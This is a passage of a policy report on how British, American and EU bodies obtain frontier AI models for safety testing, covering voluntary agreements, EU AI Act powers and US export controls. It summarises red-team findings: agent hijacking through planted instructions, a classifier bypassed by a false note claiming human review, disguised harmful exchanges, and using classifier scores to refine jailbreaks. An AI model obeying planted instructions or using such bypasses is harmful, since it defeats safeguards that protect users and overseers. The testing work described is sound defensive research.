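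The developer also has to accept that the results will be shared more widely. One of the taskforce's goals, according to the March slides, is to share findings with the national security community for use in its own work. The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so a report on how a model breaks into computers may interest it for spying as well as defence. It is unknown whether a developer can keep a finding from a particular agency.

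### What British testers receive

UK AISI also works by voluntary agreement. Some of the best descriptions of what it receives are in two accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. UK AISI welcomed both accounts in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and confirmed that the companies had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The accounts describe what the companies did, which may be more than they had promised.

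OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests, run between May and August 2025, of the company's safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI received prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models and OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning written by the monitors, which are separate models that check conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off some protections so that testers could examine the others one at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The OpenAI and UK AISI teams met about once a week.

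Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI a similar range of access, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The tests centred on its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, and the testers could see the classifiers' scores. If rewording a blocked prompt lowers its danger score from 0.95 to 0.80, a tester who sees the scores learns that the rewording helped, even though an ordinary attacker would see only a second refusal. Anthropic also supplied versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. It also shared documents, including a record of known weaknesses.

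This is much more than CAISI's published terms provide for, though CAISI also received much of it. The two bodies differ more in their resources and in what they publish. CAISI can call on American weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, but it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to ABC News. UK AISI kept publishing results on named American models throughout 2026, while CAISI stopped. Neither company's account includes a minimum testing period, a deadline for delivering a model or a promise to wait for the results.

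Some governments have narrower agreements. Japan's AI Safety Institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 to exchange information and good practice on evaluation methods (Japan AISI, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。*, 2025). The institute's summary does not mention model access.

### What each side can offer and withhold

An agency can offer a company little besides its help, but for some risks, above all nuclear weapons, the company would struggle to find that help elsewhere. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, on a classifier for nuclear misuse. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, the company used the classifier on real conversations with Claude and planned to share the approach with other developers through their industry body.

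The agency also gives developers credibility, since they can tell customers and legislators that government experts have examined their models. ABC News reported that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company might do this because the tests improve its products, because it would rather deal with a friendly technical office than with a regulator, or for both reasons.

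The developer controls the model, so it can refuse access, delay it or supply a limited version. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, although the institute had been testing the company's models before release for more than two years. Access can also be narrower than intended, as when a configuration problem kept the institute from checking GPT-5.5's repaired safeguards.

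American companies are under some pressure when they negotiate voluntary agreements with their own government. The agreements of May 2026 came a day after reports that the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic faced additional pressure. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were unresolved when news of its renegotiated deal with CAISI came out. Nothing public ties either pressure to a particular clause, but a company that expects a new law or is losing government business has good reason to cooperate with a government office's voluntary requests. Britain has much less of this leverage over companies based in the United States.

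CAISI is also unstable, so a developer that hands over a list of its model's weaknesses can't be sure that the people who promised confidentiality will still be there a few months later. As of May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing. Its director Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By October the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

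### Whether dependence softens criticism

Wählisch argues that reliance on goodwill creates an imbalance. An institute needs a company's models to do meaningful work, so it could lose future cooperation if it criticises the company too forcefully. The company can gain credibility by citing the government's tests in its own reports without disclosing what the testers found, how it responded, or whether the institute considered the response adequate.

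This is difficult to test, because a softened report may look just like a favourable one. But one can check whether an agency publishes findings that embarrass its partners, and whether it then loses access. UK AISI has published such findings, including its successful attacks on the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and other models, and attempts by OpenAI and Anthropic models to cheat in its tests. OpenAI did not end the institute's access, and the institute later tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards disabled.

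Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was more likely a response to a request from the Trump administration than a punishment. The administration had asked developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release and later reversed the request, according to an October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

CAISI's record is harder to interpret. Much of its best-known public criticism concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, so CAISI can test them without the company's goodwill. But its memoranda with partners provide for confidential sharing of results on their models. This difference could reflect a fear of losing access, but CAISI could also be following instructions, since the AI Action Plan calls for published evaluations of Chinese models, specifically for censorship and agreement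 with Communist Party positions.

The best-documented pressure on CAISI to stay quiet has come from its own government, which stopped the public reports in June. ABC News cites critics who fear that closer White House control could lead the centre to alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and money. If the critics are right, a legal power to demand models would not solve the problem, because the centre would still answer to the same officials.

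The British evidence therefore counts against the strong version of the dependence objection, that an institute can't risk publishing bad news about its partners. Dependence may still have a milder effect on the wording or timing of what an institute publishes, or on which findings it leaves out.

### What the tests have changed

The main reply to Wählisch is that voluntary terms bring earlier and deeper access than an inspector would get. A company has much more reason to show unfinished safeguards and known weaknesses to people who will help repair them than to someone who could fine it. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that testers find more through long cooperation than through a single test before launch. Both companies have an interest in keeping the arrangements voluntary, but they also describe specific repairs.

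CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, is the most concrete American example. In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its staff then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

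UK AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports over the summer of 2025. Some described gaps that let harmful material enter or leave the product without setting off any check. OpenAI responded by changing its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques and after triggering so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account.

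Government testers found that they could get past an early Anthropic classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the weakness. Another attack disguised a harmful exchange so that the usual detection methods missed it, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that one attack. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI also claims credit for security improvements at both companies, but it refers readers to the companies' own accounts for the details.

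These cases show that voluntary testing can change a product. They were easy cases because the company wanted the repair as much as the testers did. A broken safeguard embarrasses the developer, who can often fix it without losing sales. An agency's dependence on the developer would matter most if it found the model itself too dangerous to release, because the two would then have conflicting interests. Neither company's account describes a government finding that delayed or stopped a launch. Anthropic did hold back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the concerns it gave came from its own researchers.

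Early access is valuable even for ordinary repairs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that a later review of Mythos 5.1 could still find problems, but that UK AISI would miss the period when Anthropic could change the safeguards before launch. In the ChatGPT Agent tests, for example, CAISI used its early access to learn how the system worked, but it attacked the released version, which customers were already using.

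## Where the law can require access

The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer that refuses to let it test a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Britain has no such law, and its ministers and parliamentary committees disagree about whether it needs one.

### Which models the AI Act covers

To count as general-purpose under the Act, a model must have "significant generality" and be able to do a wide range of tasks competently (the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* prints the definition beside the legal text). Developers of these models generally have to keep technical documentation. If a model has "systemic risk", which broadly means it is as capable as the most advanced models, Article 55 also requires them to test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. As adopted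 in 2024, Article 51 presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

Article 2 covers any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so Anthropic and OpenAI must comply for the models they sell in Europe.

It is less certain that the Commission can require access to a model before it goes on sale there. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be well before release. The Commission's procedural rules also allow it to keep a model off the market in an emergency. It could therefore argue for early access to a model that is about to launch in Europe. Its argument would be much weaker for a model that the company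 uses only internally, or offers only to American organisations such as the named partners in Project Glasswing.

### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission can start by requesting information from developers under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls these requests the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge whether a developer is complying without reliable information about what its models can do and how it trained them. A company that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine.

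The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the board that represents the member states. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act when the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, though that wording doesn't require an alert. Before demanding access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The demand must state the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

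The AI Office can enforce its demands for access under Article 92, but it has to choose a model and justify the choice each time. The article does not require providers to submit every new model before release. CAISI's memoranda provide for access to all major new models, but they are not legally binding.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, including a helpful-only version if staff can use one. The developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. The rules do not mention reduced-safeguard models by name,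 but a model that refuses test questions is arguably such a constraint. The Commission may therefore request more access than UK AISI or CAISI is known to receive.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, a test on the developer's servers could reveal the agency's private questions. But the logs also protect against testers who misuse a model, which matters most when the model has no safeguards.

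The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing on its behalf, whether from the scientific panel, through an open call or through ordinary procurement. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, but they could count against private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which gained much of their experience by working with developers. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The developer can object to an expert who does not meet the legal criteria.

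If the developer refuses access, the Commission can open proceedings. It must send the company its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply, and let it see the case file on request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

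A fine could come long after the model's launch, so the emergency powers may matter more. Before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping the model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it has made an initial finding that the developer broke the Act.

### When enforcement began

The Act's duties have applied to developers of newly released models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The July rules on evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

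The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the package did not affect the powers that began in August. The European Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and it marks none in Article 92.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used its power to demand access. Neither Article 92 nor the July rules require it to announce a demand, so one could be under way without outsiders knowing. ENISA negotiated its access to Mythos. National authorities can also ask the Commission to act. In Germany, BNetzA can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model when BNetzA's own supervision requires it, as Pralle, Frei and colleagues explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026).

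### What the Code of Practice asks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate models with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

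After releasing a model, developers who have signed the chapter are to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model produces written reasoning, evaluators should be able to see that too.

These evaluators do not have to be government agencies, so a developer can satisfy the Code by choosing a private firm. The AI Office then receives the developer's report, including the outside results, but may never test the model itself. Signing the Code is optional. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

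### Britain's promised bill

In 2024 the British government promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it had still not introduced a bill by September 2026, as Heaton notes in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* (2026). Voluntary access was already in doubt before the 2024 election, when a parliamentary committee raised concerns about reports that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models, according to Computer Weekly.

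Ministers have continued to defend the voluntary system. In April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that nearly all AI should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a model whose danger lies in what anyone could do with it.

Narayan made his fullest case on 8 July 2026, in evidence recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had used a statute to obtain models before release. Britain had no such statute, he said, but had tested all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited the expertise the state had built up, and argued that any change should be judged by whether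 it would improve on that result. He did not rule out legislation.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat member of the committee, replied that the access was less complete than it sounded. UK AISI had been unable to verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and had only interim results on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a shortened testing period. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models, but described Britain's access as a "very tenuous ability". He conceded that Britain could not stop a release, and added that it could not stop capable Chinese models from spreading either.

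Two months later, Anthropic left UK AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, although the institute's skill had not changed, which showed how tenuous its access was. A statute would probably not have solved the problem, since the company was likely responding to a request from the US government. A British law could have made Anthropic choose between satisfying the US government and selling the model in Britain, and Anthropic might have chosen to delay the British release.

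On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, called for an AI bill and a single regulator established by law. Its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), points out that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions, so the bill it wants is much broader than a law on access to frontier models. The bill would require prior approval for some high-risk systems. The government had two months to reply, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

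In November, the renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed frontier models directly in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models and to halt their deployment. The committee praises UK AISI's work but says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety. It recommends legislation alongside an international convention, partly because most leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

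Alongside *Guardrails for growth*, the committee published a call for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. A company with models in several markets would find one set of rules easier to follow than many. But the United States would have to agree, and if the British government waited for that agreement, it would continue to rely on voluntary access.

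Anyone drafting a British bill will also have to define what must be tested. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether a legal duty would cover only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. A law limited to the model could miss much of the risk, because a company can add new tools after the test.

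### Calls for mandatory tests

In September 2026 a group of governments proposed mandatory testing at the international level. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, has signatories from 20 countries, including German chancellor Friedrich Merz and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Britain and France were not on the list. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

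The statement calls for companies to adopt safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. The signatories do not promise to pass laws requiring this testing. The statement also asks United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. It is not legally binding, and neither the United States nor China had signed it by 23 September, according to *KI unter Kontrolle* (Ben, 2026). For Germany and the Commission, it still goes beyond existing law, because the AI Act does not require an independent test of every frontier model before release.

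The pledge that governments and leading AI companies made in Paris on 9 November is also voluntary. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, as Teige reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026).

Germany's TÜV association, whose members inspect cars, lifts and industrial plants, made a similar demand at the start of November. In *Frontier-KI*, the association and its AI testing venture, TÜV AI.Lab, call for independent evaluations while a model is in development, before release and during use. They also want inspectors who know the industry to take part when a company connects AI to, for example, a power plant. The association's members stand to gain business from such a system. Still, the proposal fills a gap, because testing a model on its own cannot show how it will behave once it controls machinery.

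### What compulsion gains and what it costs

An agency with a legal power to require access knows what it may ask for, can set a deadline, and does not lose its access because a company's management or a foreign government changes its mind. The law also treats competitors alike. Under voluntary terms, a company that delays a launch to give testers three weeks with a model is at a disadvantage to a rival that refuses and launches at once. The most cautious developers therefore have a reason to want a common rule, if the government enforces it against everyone.

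The main drawback of mandatory access is that companies may do only what the law requires. The Commission can order a developer to hand over its weights, but it would struggle to order close, continuing help like that which OpenAI gave UK AISI in 2025. A company that expects a fine has reason to let its lawyers check every answer and not to mention weaknesses that the agency has not found.

This concern can extend to bodies that cannot issue fines. Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may hesitate to share confidential information with Germany's new institute, because BNetzA, one of the two authorities behind it, could use the information to ask the Commission to intervene. They suggest that the institute share only general findings with the authorities, without naming developers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow frontier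 AI bill but argues that UK AISI should stay out of regulation to keep its standing as a trusted technical body.

Separating the two roles would protect voluntary cooperation, but if the research institute found that a model was dangerous and could not tell the regulator which one, the regulator would have to discover the problem itself. A law could allow an exception for severe risks, and developers would then know in advance which findings could lead to enforcement.

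Critics of compulsion also warn that companies will delay their models or keep them out of markets with strict rules. The best evidence on this is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

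The delays rarely affected the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Britain never had to wait for it. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the start. Delays also became less common over time, and the study found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

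Regulation appears to have caused most of the delays. The researchers tentatively name it as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases, usually because of data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data. British and EU data protection laws are broadly similar, but the EU had more delays, which the researchers attribute to tougher enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. This suggests that companies respond to uncertainty about how an authority will act as well as to the law itself. The Commission's July rules may reduce that uncertainty because they set out in advance what an evaluation can involve.

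The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The record on data protection is therefore a reason to expect that a new access power would cause some delays, but not a basis for estimating how many. The risk may be greater for Britain than for the EU, since a company loses less by staying out of a smaller market.

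Threatening to exclude a company from the market also works poorly for the models that governments most want to examine. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, European agencies were asking for the model, so a ban on selling it in Europe would not have helped them. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw both Mythos and the more widely available Fable in June 2026. Although the Commission can fine a company for refusing access, it cannot lift a US order that forbids the company from granting it.

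## How the United States controls which foreign governments get access

During 2026 the Trump administration became closely involved in deciding who could use the most capable American models, and when. It set up a voluntary pre-release review, imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and asked companies not to give new models to British testers until American officials had tested them. An allied agency could lose access suddenly even if it was on good terms with the developer.

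### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing the strongest models.

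The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is above the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Because the process is classified, a foreign agency can't predict which models the US government will want to review. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not meet it unless it was also good at hacking.

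Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the federal government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the 30 days run before general release, and that lobbying reportedly shortened the period from 90 days. But in the order itself, they run "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release.

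Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March 2027 and release it to the public on 1 April. The US government could have access from 30 January. An allied testing body would have a month with the model before its public release if it counted as a trusted partner, and otherwise would get no early access.

The order does not mention foreign governments. Its two stated purposes for choosing partners are to promote secure innovation and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A foreign agency that defends power grids and hospitals might fit the second purpose, but a research institute such as UK AISI, which wants to test the model itself, fits less easily. The order's examples of organisations that should get help with access are all domestic, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order creates no rights enforceable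 against the US government, so an ally that is not chosen as a partner cannot use it to challenge that decision.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the arrangement a "preview of the preview". It contrasts the order with the EU AI Act, which also lets a public authority demand access but sets out the grounds in a published law. Under the American order, outsiders can't see the criteria or the results. The NSA may also have its own use for the models it classifies. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries.

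### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a general-use model of the same class as Mythos 5 but with stronger safeguards. Ten days after signing the order, the administration cut off foreign access to both models by other means.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export control directive on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

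The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The reason for the letter is less certain, because the fullest account comes from Anthropic, which opposed the directive. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it identified only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could also find them without a jailbreak.

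Anthropic conceded that Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a model. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

The legal basis for the directive was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. A letter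 covering every foreigner, for models that had been under no export controls, was unprecedented.

The directive also excluded people who could have helped assess the reported jailbreak. UK AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, alongside the US government and private evaluators, but the ban covered all foreign nationals and made no exception for the institute's British staff.

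Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend after the directive lobbying the White House to restore British access, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The reported answer was "zero chance", but that account relies on an anonymous source, so the refusal is less certain than the directive. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had also offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the directive ended the offer within days.

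European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in mid-June. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, but Chatham House reports attempts at the summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give certain countries access to the most advanced models.

On 26 June Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to a select group of large American companies and agencies. The Commerce Department withdrew the directive on 30 June, a date Digital Policy Alert also records. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

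Mythos 5 took longer to return to foreign users. After the legal ban had ended, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more organisations, including international partners.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. Instead, at the government's request, it offered a preview to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, goes further and says the government vetted them. OpenAI also said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default.

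Unlike the restriction on Anthropic's models, this one kept out most American customers as well as foreigners, and OpenAI agreed to it without a known legal order. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light for a broad launch", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The delay had lasted 12 days.

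### Whether the voluntary review amounts to licensing

The White House finished the framework in early August and went over it with selected companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor reported that companies outside the meetings did not learn what the document said, and that some in the industry feared these companies would stay out of the framework because they knew too little about it.

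Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Open models are exempt. During the review, which involves several parts of the administration, models must be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The sources could not say whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The EU declined to comment on this, and Britain did not respond.

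In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article published on 13 October, Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, where he had made the argument in August. In his view, the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He attributes this control to the combination of a voluntary review and the example of Anthropic, whose models the government had forced offline. Other companies know what can happen if they displease the administration, so they have a strong reason to comply with its requests.

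Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order on 26 June a de facto system of involuntary pre-approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration's denial is in the order itself, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That clause limits only the powers the section creates. The Commerce Department controls exports under a separate law, which allows it to require a licence. A company may therefore still need permission to give its model to a foreigner, even if the order contains no licensing requirement.

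Conner's description fits the launch of GPT-5.6 well. OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request, and it launched the model broadly after officials approved. The evidence for a permanent system is weaker, because only one company complied with one request. It did so two weeks after the government had acted against its rival, but did not say that fear of the same treatment had influenced it. A developer can still legally release a model without joining the framework, though it would risk another directive.

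Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Under such public rules, foreign governments could still lose access, but they could at least find out why. Conner's October article lists as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all.

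### Mythos 5.1 and the British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The company said in its announcement that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

A week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received the model before release, although comparable American organisations had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the newspaper's account that British officials feared American AI companies were becoming more protectionist in general. The British government did not criticise Anthropic publicly. A spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release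 the previous week. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model.

An explanation emerged on 24 September, two days after Trump met the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, in New York. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

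The request is fairly well supported, by one newspaper's reporting and an official of the affected government. The claim that it caused Anthropic's decision is a reasonable inference. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts two occasions within a month on which Anthropic declined to submit a model, but Stan names only Mythos 5.1.

Politico attributes the reasons to a single unnamed senior administration official, who said the United States wanted to review new models first and make sure its own systems were secure before partners received them. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model.

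That last claim is hard to check. UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and GPT-6 Astra before its September release. American officials may have tested both models first, in which case the policy existed but caused little trouble. Mythos 5.1 would then be the first known model that UK AISI did not get to test before launch.

The two reasons also imply different waits for allies. If the US government only wants to test the model first, allies can have it as soon as testing ends. If the government wants to secure American systems first, allies could wait far longer, because an organisation may need months to fix the flaws a model finds.

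A fair argument for some delay is that a model that finds serious vulnerabilities is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each additional recipient adds some risk of a leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so delaying British defenders' access leaves the same flaws unrepaired for longer. A testing institute also poses less risk than a large group of companies, and Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations.

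The United States may also lose useful test results. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called withholding Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. Chatham House had argued in July that restricting foreign safety institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a shared crisis, such as an AI-enabled financial crash, and weakens the evidence and cooperation that countries would need in one.

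Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected such controls to continue. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. If he is right, better security or faster testing in London would not fully remove Washington's objection. McBride concluded that a British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was not serious.

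### How waiting shortens a test

Even a modest American head start can use up most of the time available for testing before a release. Suppose a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and the American review takes 25 days. An ally that must wait for the review to end has five days to test the model. If the review takes 30 days or more, the ally has no time to test before release.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume a single release date for everyone outside government. No published rule sets how long an American review lasts.

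| Arrangement | Handover before release | US review | Ally's time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments test at once | 30 days | 25 days | 30 days |
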